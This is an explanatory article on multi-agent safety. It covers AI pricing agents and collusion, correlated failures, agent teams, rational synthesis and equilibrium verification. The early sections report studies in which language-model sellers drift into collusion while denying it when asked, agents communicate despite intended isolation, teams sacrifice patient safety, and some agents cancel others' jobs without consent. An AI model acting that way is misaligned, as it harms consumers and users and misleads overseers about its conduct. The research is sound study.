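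A regulator who tested the software at a station whose neighbouring competitor didn't use it would have found nothing wrong. Questioning the program may not help either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not.

### A new version overnight

Suppose a third firm's verified program holds stock that it can sell at a profit only while the two sellers charge at least 1.70. The firm's engineers have seen them charge 1.78 for a year. That record may be a poor guide to future prices once one seller's owner installs a different program, even one that is just as good.

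Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing sellers that had each finished learning with a different partner. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, because each seller had learned to coordinate with its old partner and hardly anyone else. The new pairs then recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Measurements taken before the swap, just after it and a while later would have shown high, low and high prices, even though costs and demand had not changed.

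If the neighbour is a language model, its owner can cause such a change by editing a sentence in its prompt. Fish and colleagues' two prompts differed only in the last lines of their opening paragraph. When each firm was given a different prompt, the seller with the first prompt charged less than it had against a copy of itself. A neighbour may therefore also change its behaviour because someone has edited the prompt of another system it interacts with. Edits don't always work as expected. Telling the models to prefer earlier profits should make a rational seller less willing to collude, but it left the average price almost unchanged.

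### Shared errors and open channels

Engineers often protect a system by having several checkers examine the same decision. Suppose three AI systems screen payments, and each misses 1% of the fraudulent ones. If their errors are independent, all three will miss about one fraudulent payment in a million. But if half of each system's misses come from a blind spot in a base model they share, all three will miss about one in 200. Testing any single checker would show a 1% miss rate in both cases. These joint failures can happen without an adversary, unlike the failure of the two price feeds in the previous section, which an adversary had to work to cause.

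*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how the same individual behaviour can produce different group results. In its experiment, groups of nine agents requested services with limited capacity, and at most eight of the nine requests could succeed. In some groups all nine agents saw the same random number, while in others each agent saw a different one. Across the experiment, both arrangements used the same numbers and prompts, and in two of the models tested, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate under both. Groups whose members saw different numbers still wasted less capacity, because the agents were less likely to choose the same service.

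The experiment varied what the agents read but did not compare agents from the same base model with agents from different ones. It is therefore still unknown how often shared training makes real systems fail together. The payment checker arithmetic shows that even a modest overlap in failures would matter.

Isolation is a separate assumption, and an operator's intention to keep agents apart does not establish it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

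Communication can also improve results. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave several users an agent each and made the agents share a resource. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value if they could exchange messages and 7% if they could not. In a simulated clinic, the same model dealt successfully with 69.5% of urgent patients when agents could message each other directly and 81% when they could not, though they could still read shared patient notes. An engineer who wrongly assumes that agents are isolated may therefore not know whether they will do better or worse than predicted.

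### Teams of agents that behave well alone

Language-model agents increasingly work in teams, where they are one another's neighbours. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine running on the same Claude model. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. No agent had a hostile role or a conflicting goal.

One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 to meet the first target. Each treated patient cost $4,000 and each of the others cost $500, so the average would be at least $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which target the agents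 gave up.

Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, a team's share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The ranking was different on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Upgrading a team from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview would have made it much less safe on the sepsis task but safer, relative to a single agent, on the news task.

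Judging by the transcripts, this seems to happen because a coder responsible for one module often never ran the finished program on real data, and one that did see patients going untreated was less likely to fix the problem if the fault was in another module. Owners usually want an agent to stay within its assigned task. Srinivasan and colleagues found that whether anyone tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the safety gap on the sepsis task. These behaviours explained the gap on the news task less clearly.

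Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification for all the agents. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so the remedy may work less well with other models.

Paliskara and colleagues' agents worked for different people, which is closer to the situation at a contract's boundary. For comparison, they also had a single coordinator serve all the users. The results for Opus 5 were:

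| Shared resource | Separate agents, with messages | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of best possible value) | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline (share of best possible value) | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar, with each patient's facts spread over several calls (urgent patients dealt with successfully) | 70.2% | 84.6% |

The failures had different causes. In the computing budget setting, many agents in large teams never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In a fourth setting, personal assistants placed group orders, and one user had a special request. The request was nearly always delivered to the agent placing the order, but the agent had seen it before committing in only about two thirds of cases with some models and roughly half or fewer with others. Blocking the order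 until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, while rerunning them without this change fixed 45.5%.

The assumptions a component can make also depend on which models its neighbours use. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. A contract that assumes "nobody else will cancel this job" might therefore pass every test among Opus 5 agents, then fail when a colleague introduces an agent based on a different model. The exact counts are less certain than the difference between models, because another model judged whether there had been consent and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.

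With better instructions, teams of Opus 5 agents dealt successfully with 95.3% of the clinic's urgent patients, more than the coordinator's 84.3%. But nobody could have used tests of a single agent to predict either the original shortfall or the improvement. Checking the safety of each agent alone does not establish how the group will behave, because each check leaves out the other agents. Testing the whole group is better, but the result applies only to that group. If a team can include the same model more than once, five models make 70 possible teams of four, and adding a sixth model raises the number to 126.

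## Rational synthesis: building a system for neighbours with goals

Engineers who cannot test every possible group of neighbours can reason from what the neighbours want. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2024), in *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*, argue that people and autonomous robots are often too complex to model accurately, but that their overall goals are easier to identify. A component then has to work only when its neighbours act in line with those goals.

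*Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) turned this idea into a synthesis problem. The system has to cope only with strategies that make sense given its neighbours' goals, so it can sometimes meet specifications that would be impossible to meet against every strategy of the environment.

### What tit for tat achieves

Their main example has two peers in a file-sharing network. Both want to go on downloading forever, and neither has any interest in uploading. At each step, peer i decides whether to upload (uᵢ) and whether to try to download (dᵢ), and a download succeeds only if the other peer is uploading. The goals are:

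- φ₀ = □◇(d₀ ∧ u₁): peer 0 downloads successfully infinitely often.
- φ₁ = □◇(d₁ ∧ u₀): peer 1 does too.

Suppose an engineer is building peer 0. No strategy achieves φ₀ against every possible peer 1, because peer 1 might never upload. But peer 0 can announce that it will play tit for tat, which means uploading at the first step and then copying whatever peer 1 did one step earlier. It also tries to download at every step. The argument that this works is short:

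1. Peer 1 reaches its goal only if peer 0 uploads infinitely often.
2. After the first step, peer 0 uploads only if peer 1 has just uploaded, so peer 1 has to upload infinitely often.
3. Peer 0 is always trying to download, so each of those uploads gives it a successful download, and φ₀ holds.

Peer 1 can reach its goal, for instance by uploading at every step, so if it is rational it will reach that goal somehow. Every way of reaching it also achieves φ₀, so the engineer doesn't need to predict peer 1's pattern of uploads.

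In general, the designer starts with a specification φ₀ for the system and a goal φᵢ for each of n neighbours, all written in LTL. A solution is a list of strategies (σ₀, σ₁, …, σₙ) that meets two conditions:

- The run that these strategies produce satisfies φ₀.
- With σ₀ fixed, the neighbours' strategies (σ₁, …, σₙ) are in equilibrium.

A neighbour's payoff is 1 if it reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. For a Nash equilibrium, the second condition therefore means that a neighbour that misses its goal could not have reached it by changing only its own strategy. The system doesn't need an incentive to follow σ₀, because its designer controls it.

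### One good equilibrium, or all of them

In this definition, the designer also chooses the neighbours' strategies and assumes that they will follow them. Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2016), in *Synthesis with rational environments*, considered this too optimistic, since a neighbour may prefer another strategy that serves it equally well, and there may be no way to suggest one to it. They proposed a stronger version, which later papers call non-cooperative:

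- Cooperative: there are strategies σ₀, σ₁, …, σₙ such that the neighbours are in equilibrium and φ₀ holds.
- Non-cooperative: there is a strategy σ₀ such that φ₀ holds in every equilibrium the neighbours could reach once σ₀ is fixed.

A second file-sharing example shows the difference. The system is now a hub that connects two peers and decides when each may download. A peer can download only if the other peer uploaded one step earlier. The hub wants both peers to upload infinitely often, and each peer wants to download infinitely often.

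Suppose the hub allows every possible download. If both peers play tit for tat, they reach their goals, so they are in equilibrium, and the hub reaches its goal too. But if neither peer ever uploads, they are also in equilibrium, because a peer that started uploading alone would only help the other. The hub's strategy therefore solves the cooperative problem but not the non-cooperative one.

Kupferman and colleagues conclude that the non-cooperative problem has no solution here. That is right if the hub has no files of its own, because then a peer can never gain by being the only one to upload. But in their formulas the rule about downloads is only part of the hub's goal, so the hub could threaten to break it. A hub with its own copies of the files could let both peers download for as long as both upload at every step. The first time anyone missed a step, the hub would permanently bar whoever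 missed it and serve the other forever. Each peer could then reach its goal by always uploading, whatever the other did, and would fail if it was the first to miss a step. In every equilibrium, therefore, both peers would upload at every step, and the hub would never have to carry out its threat.

Their other example has two neighbours with goals ◇p ∨ ◇q and ◇r ∨ ◇s, so each can succeed in two ways. The system needs p and r to happen, but it controls only an unrelated signal t, so it cannot threaten the neighbours. A designer can suggest p and r, and the neighbours would have no reason to refuse, but q and s would satisfy their goals equally well.

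Only the non-cooperative form provides a guarantee. Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard (2017) point out in *The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games* that a cooperative solution guarantees nothing if the neighbours choose a different equilibrium from the one the designer had in mind. The cooperative form is still useful for designing a published standard. Fisman and colleagues note that a programmer who implements a standard usually expects other programs to follow it too, and if the standard is an equilibrium, nobody gains by departing from it alone. *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) also assumes that agents will follow the equilibrium they are given, and looks for one in which enough of them reach their goals.

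Even the non-cooperative form has a loophole, because "every equilibrium satisfies φ₀" is true when there are no equilibria. Suppose two neighbours each choose a bit at the first step, and one wants the bits to match while the other wants them to differ. Whatever they choose, one of them would have done better by choosing the other bit, so no pair of deterministic strategies is an equilibrium. By Kupferman and colleagues' definition, any system would then meet any specification.

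*Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, 2015) closes the loophole by requiring that at least one equilibrium exists. This requirement matters in a recent proof in *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2026). There, no run can satisfy the system's goal, so the system can "succeed" only by ensuring that its neighbour always has a better strategy to switch to. The system that never granted anything likewise met its specification by making the assumption false.

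### Six ideas of rational behaviour

Nash equilibrium is one of several ways to describe what a rational neighbour does. The table compares six of them, using the hub that has no files of its own and allows every possible download. The last column shows whether the hub can rely on both peers to keep uploading.

| Notion | Assumed behaviour | What the designer must know | Does the hub succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
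| Dominant strategies | Each neighbour plays a strategy that is best whatever the others do | Their goals, and that such strategies exist | Not applicable, since neither peer has one |
| Nash equilibrium | Each plays a best response to the others | Their goals, and that each correctly expects what the others will do | No |
| Subgame-perfect equilibrium | Each plays a best response after every possible history | The same, and that they stay rational after mistakes | No |
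| Assume-guarantee synthesis | All neighbours reach their goals | Their goals, and that they will succeed | Yes |
| Admissibility | No neighbour plays a dominated strategy | Their goals | No |
| Pareto-optimal response | The neighbours act as a group and miss no improvement that costs none of them anything | All the group's goals, and that its members cooperate | Yes |

A dominant strategy is the easiest to rely on, because a neighbour can choose it without predicting what others will do, but few games have one. In the hub example, peer 2's strategy might be to upload forever only if peer 1 uploads at the first step, or only if peer 1 doesn't. No single strategy for peer 1 is best in both cases, so peer 1 has no dominant strategy.

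**Subgame-perfect equilibrium** excludes empty threats. Fisman and colleagues illustrate such a threat with a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The players are in a Nash equilibrium when the first demands everything and the second rejects every offer, even though rejecting a generous offer would be irrational.

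The two original peers have a similar problem if both play tit for tat. This is a Nash equilibrium, but if both ever miss the same step, they keep copying each other and neither uploads again. Either could restart the exchange with a single upload, so the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect. Suggesting that peer 1 always upload while peer 0 plays tit for tat fixes this.

Subgame perfection makes a cooperative solution more credible but weakens a non-cooperative guarantee. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so a system that is safe only in the subgame-perfect ones is safe against fewer behaviours than one that is safe in every Nash equilibrium. *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives* (2024) studies the non-cooperative case.

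**Secure equilibrium**, which Chatterjee and Henzinger developed with Jurdziński, assumes some spite. Each player first tries to reach its own goal and then, if it can do so at no cost to itself, tries to make the others fail. Chatterjee and Henzinger based assume-guarantee synthesis on this idea. For several players, Brenguier and colleagues write its requirement on each player's strategy as

(all the other players reach their goals) ⇒ φᵢ,

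whatever strategies the others use. Tit for tat has this property, since every run in which peer 1 reaches its goal also satisfies φ₀. Peer 1 could therefore be spiteful, or could have stumbled on its strategy by accident, without doing peer 0 any harm.

Bloem and colleagues show that every solution of assume-guarantee synthesis also solves the cooperative problem with Nash equilibria, but not the other way round. A cooperative solution can fail when a neighbour switches to different behaviour that still meets the neighbour's own specification. But the assume-guarantee condition guarantees nothing if a neighbour fails to reach its goal, perhaps because it has crashed or is badly designed.

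**Admissibility** requires less of the neighbours. One strategy dominates another if, whatever the other players do, it reaches the goal whenever the other strategy does, and it also succeeds in at least one case where the other fails. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (Brenguier, Clemente et al., 2015) gives an example in which a neighbour can wait in one state forever or move on, and moving on lets both it and the system reach their goals. Waiting forever is dominated, so the system can rely on the neighbour to move on.

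In assume-admissible synthesis, each player looks for an admissible strategy that wins against all admissible strategies of the others. If there are several solutions, each player can choose its strategy from any of them, and the resulting combination is also a solution. Nash equilibria lack this property. When two cars meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right, but the cars crash if each driver follows a different one. Designers who cannot talk to one another therefore have a good reason to prefer admissibility.

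However, it cannot justify tit for tat, which influences a neighbour only if the neighbour knows it is facing that strategy. Never uploading is admissible for peer 1 because an odd peer 0 might keep uploading unless peer 1 uploads, and then stop for good. Against that opponent, never uploading succeeds and any strategy that uploads fails.

**Pareto-optimal responses** are a suitable assumption for neighbours that can coordinate. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin treat these neighbours as one player with several goals, who sees the system's strategy and then chooses a run. A run is Pareto-optimal if no other run available under that strategy is better for one goal without being worse for another. The problem is called Stackelberg-Pareto synthesis, after the economic term for a game in which a leader commits first.

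For example, suppose two robots can respond in three ways, which take them (3, 5), (4, 4) or (5, 5) minutes. They would never choose the third, but the designer has to prepare for the other two because nobody has specified how the robots trade one's time against the other's. In the hub example, peers who coordinate would both upload, since that is the only way for both to reach their goals.

Some neighbours may coordinate without all of them doing so. Nash equilibrium covers only deviations by a single agent, so it is a poor fit if one company owns several of the neighbours. Kupferman and colleagues also allow h-resilient equilibria, in which no group of up to h agents can gain by deviating together, and t-immune equilibria, in which deviations by up to t agents leave the rest no worse off.

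### Where the premises fail

All of these notions require the designer to know the neighbours' goals, and a small error can ruin the result. Suppose peer 0's designer assumes that peer 1 wants files repeatedly, but peer 1 wants only one, so its goal is ◇(d₁ ∧ u₀). Tit for tat begins with an upload, so peer 1 gets its file at the first step and can leave without uploading anything.

A neighbour whose goal holds whatever happens is as hard to handle as an adversary, because everything it does is rational and the non-cooperative problem becomes ordinary worst-case synthesis again. The same can happen when a neighbour cannot achieve its goal. *The Complexity of Rational Synthesis* (Condurache, Filiot and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the neighbour decides whether to enter the state the system wants to reach, and the system then decides whether to move on to the state the neighbour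 wants. If the system always stays where it is, the neighbour has no reason to enter. If the system will eventually move on, the neighbour enters in every equilibrium. Rational synthesis therefore helps most when the component controls something its neighbours want and is willing to provide it.

Goals that are either met or missed also don't measure how well a peer does. A peer that uploads once in every million steps satisfies "infinitely often", and so does the peer that depends on it. In a richer definition, Kupferman and colleagues let the designer assign a whole-number reward to each combination of satisfied formulas, so that a peer could value downloading and dislike uploading. The designer then has to know the strength of the neighbour's preferences as well as their direction. The choice between the cooperative and non-cooperative forms can also matter more. In the lecture slides *Rational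 Synthesis*, Kupferman identifies the cooperative form with the best equilibrium and the non-cooperative form with the worst, and shows that the ratio between their values can be arbitrarily large.

The definitions also assume that goals stay fixed during a run. That may be reasonable for a company that has always pursued profit, but it is doubtful for an AI agent whose owner can change its instructions with one sentence. If the agent's goal changes, the system needs a new proof, even if the agent's behaviour has not visibly changed yet.

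Rational synthesis also assumes that neighbours can find their best strategies. An equilibrium requires that no better strategy exists, whether or not the neighbour could have discovered one. The best response to tit for tat is easy to find, because a peer can learn from a few rounds that uploading benefits it. A component with hundreds of internal states might have a best response that no real neighbour would find. Designers can reduce this risk by choosing strategies that are easy to respond to, even when a more complicated one looks better in theory.

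Finally, neighbours must see the system's strategy and believe it. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin state openly that the system announces its strategy at the start and may not change it later. A peer may conclude that uploading wastes bandwidth if it has never heard of tit for tat, and even if it has, it may suspect that the owner will later install different software. The hub's threat to serve files from its own copies is especially fragile, because it works only if the peers believe it without ever seeing it carried out.

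*Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2020) relaxes the assumption that everyone sees everything. It proves that rational synthesis remains solvable if the players can be ranked by how much they observe, with each seeing at least as much as the one below. For the non-cooperative form, the neighbours must also see at least as much as the system. A designer can satisfy this condition by assuming that the neighbours see everything. Berthon and colleagues say this makes the system robust to whatever the neighbours can really observe. The assumption protects against neighbours who know more than expected, but it doesn't help with a neighbour who has never noticed the system's promise.

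Any of these premises might be false, so it is sensible to keep some protection that doesn't depend on them. Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues describe "beyond worst-case" synthesis, a related approach to finding strategies that guarantee a minimum level of performance against any opponent and do better on average against the expected one. Their expected opponent is a statistical model, but a designer could reasonably want the same combination when the expected opponent is rational.

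### How hard it is to find a strategy

For goals in LTL, rational synthesis is no harder in theory than ordinary synthesis. Fisman and colleagues proved that the cooperative form is 2EXPTIME-complete for dominant strategies, Nash equilibria and subgame-perfect equilibria, and Kupferman and colleagues proved the same for the non-cooperative form. As with ordinary LTL synthesis, the time needed can grow as fast as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n measures the size of the input.

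Condurache and colleagues looked for easier cases by giving the players simpler goals in a game with an explicit list of states. In the table, P means solvable in polynomial time, and NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems are widely believed to be harder.

| Goals | Cooperative | Non-cooperative | Non-cooperative, with a fixed number of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target once | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | P |
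| Visit a target infinitely often | P | PSPACE-complete | P |
| Any LTL formula | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

For simple goals, the real guarantee therefore takes more computation than the cooperative promise when there are many neighbours, but remains manageable when there are few. Assume-admissible synthesis does well by comparison. Brenguier and colleagues solve it in polynomial time when the goals are to visit targets infinitely often, and prove that it is PSPACE-complete for a much broader class of goals.

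Costs make the non-cooperative form much harder. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin prove that when each player wants to reach a target at the lowest cost, the cooperative form with Nash equilibria is NP-complete. They solve the non-cooperative form in exponential time for a single neighbour, but leave open whether any algorithm can solve it for two or more. For Pareto-optimal responses without costs, the cooperative form is PSPACE-complete and the non-cooperative form is NEXPTIME-complete.

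*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) reports that rational synthesis for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria is undecidable in energy games, where each player has to keep a quantity such as battery charge from running out. This means no algorithm can solve every case. Decidability is still an open question for games where players care about long-run averages.

In 2026, Bruyère and colleagues found an even sharper divide for a very general description of preferences, in which an automaton reads two runs side by side and decides whether a player prefers the second. The cooperative form is PSPACE-complete. The non-cooperative form is undecidable even with one system and one neighbour, although the proof depends on the loophole about missing equilibria. However, checking whether an existing finite-state design satisfies the specification in every equilibrium is only PSPACE-complete.

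## Rational verification: checking what holds in equilibrium

Engineers often need to check whether components that already exist are safe in combination. Model checking, the standard automated method, explores every run that a model of the system can produce and reports any that violates a given property. When agents have goals, some of those runs would require an agent to act against its own interest. Rational verification excludes these runs by considering only those that can occur when the agents' strategies form an equilibrium. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for this, the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE).

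### Three questions about equilibria

Let G be a system of agents with goals, and let φ be a property written in LTL. There are three things to ask:

- Non-emptiness: does G have a Nash equilibrium at all?
- E-Nash: does φ hold in at least one equilibrium of G?
- A-Nash: does φ hold in every equilibrium of G?

If nobody can tell the neighbours which equilibrium to play, a safety claim needs a yes to both A-Nash and non-emptiness. The earlier game, in which one neighbour wants two bits to match and the other wants them to differ, has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies. The answer to A-Nash is therefore yes for both "the tank never overflows" and "the tank overflows at once", so an engineer who ran only that check could certify either claim.

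A negative answer to non-emptiness is still informative, because it means that the neighbours cannot all be behaving as the assumption describes. The answer depends on which strategies the model allows, and EVE checks only deterministic ones. If both neighbours toss fair coins, neither can improve its odds by changing its strategy alone, so they are in an equilibrium that EVE does not check for.

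A program that can decide non-emptiness can answer all three questions. A-Nash fails for φ exactly when E-Nash succeeds for ¬φ, and the equilibrium that violates φ is a counterexample that an engineer can study. E-Nash in turn reduces to non-emptiness, for example by adding two agents who play the bit-matching game but are both satisfied if φ holds. In any run that violates φ, one of them has lost and could have won by choosing the other bit, so every remaining equilibrium satisfies φ.

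A verified component's code is fixed, so the engineer should write it into the rules of the game instead of adding it as another agent with a goal. If it were an agent, it could choose any strategy, including threats against other agents that its real code would never carry out, and the check would cover a different system.

### Two robots and a narrow passage

A small example shows how EVE's procedure works. Two robots owned by different firms carry parcels through a passage with room for one. At each step, each robot either goes or waits. A robot that goes alone gets through and is ready to cross again at the next step. If both go at the same time, they jam the passage and are stuck forever. Let cᵢ mean that robot i has just crossed. Robot i's goal is □◇cᵢ, to cross infinitely often, and the warehouse's requirement is □¬jam, that the passage never jams.

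EVE first turns every goal into a parity condition, which labels each state with a whole number. The agent reaches its goal if the smallest label that keeps recurring is even. For robot 1, the state in which it has just crossed gets the label 0 and every other state gets 1. A more complicated goal may depend on what has already happened, so EVE gives each goal a small automaton to track past events.

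**Finding the punishments.** For each agent j, EVE then treats all the other agents as a single opponent whose only aim is to make j fail, which gives a two-player parity game. A state is punishing for j if the opponent can win from there. Robot 2 can make robot 1 fail by going at every step, because robot 1 then never crosses if it waits and causes a jam if it goes. Every state is therefore punishing for robot 1, and by symmetry for robot 2.

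**Searching for a path that nobody would leave.** Finally, EVE goes through each possible set of winners, the agents that reach their goals. For each set, it deletes every move at which a loser could change its own action and reach a state that is not punishing for it. It then looks for a path through the remaining moves on which all the winners reach their goals. Any such path gives an equilibrium in which everyone follows the path and, if agent j leaves it, the others switch to punishing j. The winners have no reason to leave because they already have what they want.

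With two robots there are four sets of winners to try, and each gives an equilibrium:

| Robots that reach their goals | An equilibrium run | Jam? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | They take turns | No |
| Robot 1 only | Robot 1 always goes and robot 2 always waits | No |
| Robot 2 only | Robot 2 always goes and robot 1 always waits | No |
| Neither | Both go at the first step | Yes |

The answers are yes to non-emptiness, yes to E-Nash and no to A-Nash. The jam is an equilibrium because neither robot could have done better by changing its strategy alone. If robot 1 had waited, robot 2 would still have gone at every later step. Requiring subgame perfection would not remove this equilibrium, because a robot facing an opponent that always goes can never cross, whatever has happened before.

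Now suppose the warehouse opens a slow detour that either robot can take at any step without meeting the other, and that deliveries by this route also count towards the robot's goal. Unless the passage is already jammed, a robot can reach its goal by always taking the detour, so the other robot can no longer punish it. A robot that lost could have won by taking the detour from the start, so both robots win in every equilibrium. A jam would stop both, so no equilibrium contains one. Equilibria do exist, and one is for both robots always to take the detour. The answers to A-Nash and non-emptiness are now both yes, as the safety claim required.

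The detour works even if the robots never use it, because its availability removes the threat that supported the jam. The guarantee also holds if one firm cares only about stopping the other's deliveries, since the other firm's robot can still reach its goal by itself. It fails if both firms care only about blocking each other, because a jam would then satisfy both.

Few realistic cases are this easy to work out by hand. Gutierrez and colleagues give an example with two robots that start in opposite corners of a four-by-four grid with obstacles, and each must reach the other's starting corner. The robots must move at every step, so a robot can wait only by moving back and forth between two free squares. In one layout, only the first robot has a place to do this while the other passes, and no equilibrium gets both to their corners without a crash. A layout with waiting places for both has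 a safe equilibrium. A designer might easily overlook the difference between the two layouts.

EVE takes a description of the agents in a simple programming language, with an LTL goal for each, and can print the strategies of an equilibrium it finds. Gutierrez and colleagues report that it compares favourably with earlier tools in experiments. EVE gives the same answer for bisimilar models, which can match each other's moves step by step. Under some older definitions of a strategy, rewriting a model in an equivalent form could create or destroy equilibria. Engineers routinely simplify models before checking them, so they need an answer that doesn't depend on how the model is written.

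### What the check costs

Translating the goals takes most of the computation. The number of states in the automaton for an LTL goal can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and EVE has to combine the automata for all the agents. The search for punishments then takes time polynomial in the number of states, but exponential in the number of agents and different labels. The final search for a path takes polynomial time. The number of possible sets of winners doubles with each agent, so with 20 agents there are 1,048,576 sets. The punishing states for an agent don't depend on the choice of winners, so a program needs to find them only once per agent.

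For LTL goals, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so no cleverer algorithm could avoid this growth in the worst case. In *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) looked for kinds of goals that make it easier. One is GR(1), the fragment of LTL that also makes synthesis faster. They use it in the form

(□◇ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇ψₘ) → (□◇φ₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇φₙ),

where the ψs and φs describe single states. If every ψ keeps happening, then every φ has to keep happening too. The robots' goals have this form, with no ψ at all.

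The other kind is a mean-payoff goal. An agent earns a number at each step and wants the highest possible long-run average. The results for E-Nash are:

| Agents' goals | Property to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed |
| Mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

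Checking an LTL property when agents have GR(1) or mean-payoff goals is in the same complexity class as ordinary LTL model checking, which already needs polynomial space.

Engineers can usually use the last row and the GR(1) row for safety, even though "never jam" does not have the GR(1) form. The A-Nash check for □¬jam amounts to searching for an equilibrium that satisfies ◇jam. Since a jam is permanent, ◇jam is equivalent to □◇jam, which is a GR(1) formula. For a temporary failure, such as a tank that overflows once, engineers only need to add a flag to the model that switches on at the failure and stays on.

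Mean-payoff goals also fix a weakness of the tit-for-tat example, where a peer that uploaded once every million steps still satisfied "infinitely often". Suppose a robot earns 1 for crossing the passage and 0.3 for taking the detour. Robot 2 can hold robot 1's average down to 0.3 by always going, but no lower. Each robot therefore averages at least 0.3 in every equilibrium. A jam would give both an average of 0, so it cannot occur in equilibrium. Verification can therefore check how often deliveries happen as well as whether they continue.

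However, a one-time gain does not affect the long-run average. A trader who takes $100 million from a lender and never trades again has a mean payoff of zero, the same as someone who never traded. An engineer who modelled attackers with mean payoff might find that honest behaviour is an equilibrium and overlook the theft. Mean payoff is a poor model of a thief, but it suits a neighbour that interacts with the component indefinitely and whose goal is good average performance, such as a delivery firm or a pricing program.

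All of these results assume that every agent sees the full state. Gutierrez and colleagues point out that the problem becomes undecidable with more than two agents and imperfect information, even when the model is an explicit list of states. A particular model may still be easy to settle, and some restricted classes are decidable, such as those in which the agents can be ranked by how much they see. But systems owned by competing firms rarely have access to one another's internal state, so the assumption of full information deserves as much scrutiny as the goals.

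### Faster algorithms for the punishment step

With mean-payoff goals, EVE's second step must find how low the other agents can hold an agent's average payoff when they punish it, not just whether they can make it fail. This is a two-player mean-payoff game, and whether such games can be solved in polynomial time has been a major open question for decades. Dorfman and Zwick (2026) explain in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them from scratch* that the fastest earlier methods either were fast only when the payoffs were small whole numbers, or used randomness and took subexponential time, which still grows faster than any polynomial.

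Parity games have had a quasipolynomial algorithm since 2017. Quasipolynomial time grows like n raised to a power of log n, which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than 2ⁿ. Gutierrez and colleagues wrote in 2022 that mean-payoff games already had such an algorithm too because they reduce to parity games, but the known reduction runs in the other direction. The techniques that worked for parity games brought little improvement for mean-payoff games.

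That changed on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model (Fortnow, *Open No More*, 2026). *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in theoretical computer science, lists quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. In a stochastic game, chance decides some of the moves, so these algorithms also cover agents acting in an uncertain environment.

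*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026), from the same month, addresses many of the same games with a different method. The value of a state in a game depends on the values of the states that can follow it. If a function f represents all these dependencies, solving the game means finding the list of values x for which f(x) = x. The obvious method is to guess x and apply f repeatedly. Each round multiplies the error by 1 − γ, but γ can be exponentially small. If γ is one in a billion, reducing the error to a millionth of its initial size takes about 14 billion rounds.

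Soleymani and Farina instead keep a box that is certain to contain the answer. In each round they cut an eighth off its width in every dimension, so about 104 rounds reduce it to a millionth of its original width. The difficult part is deciding which side of the box is safe to cut, which they do by splitting the dimensions into two halves, solving the smaller problems, and taking a vote over many weak answers. Unlike the algorithms in OpenAI's collection, their method does not rely on a special property of games, that raising the value of one state never lowers another's.

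These results bound how the worst case grows, and the bounds are still enormous for a game of moderate size. Soleymani and Farina's bound grows roughly like exp(log³ d), where d is the number of states. Even if the unknown constant in the exponent were 1, the bound would be about 10¹⁴³ for a thousand states, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ᵈ. Many practical games are far easier than the worst case. Soleymani and Farina cite recent proofs that mean-payoff games without chance moves can be solved in polynomial time, in a precise average sense, after small random changes to their payoffs.

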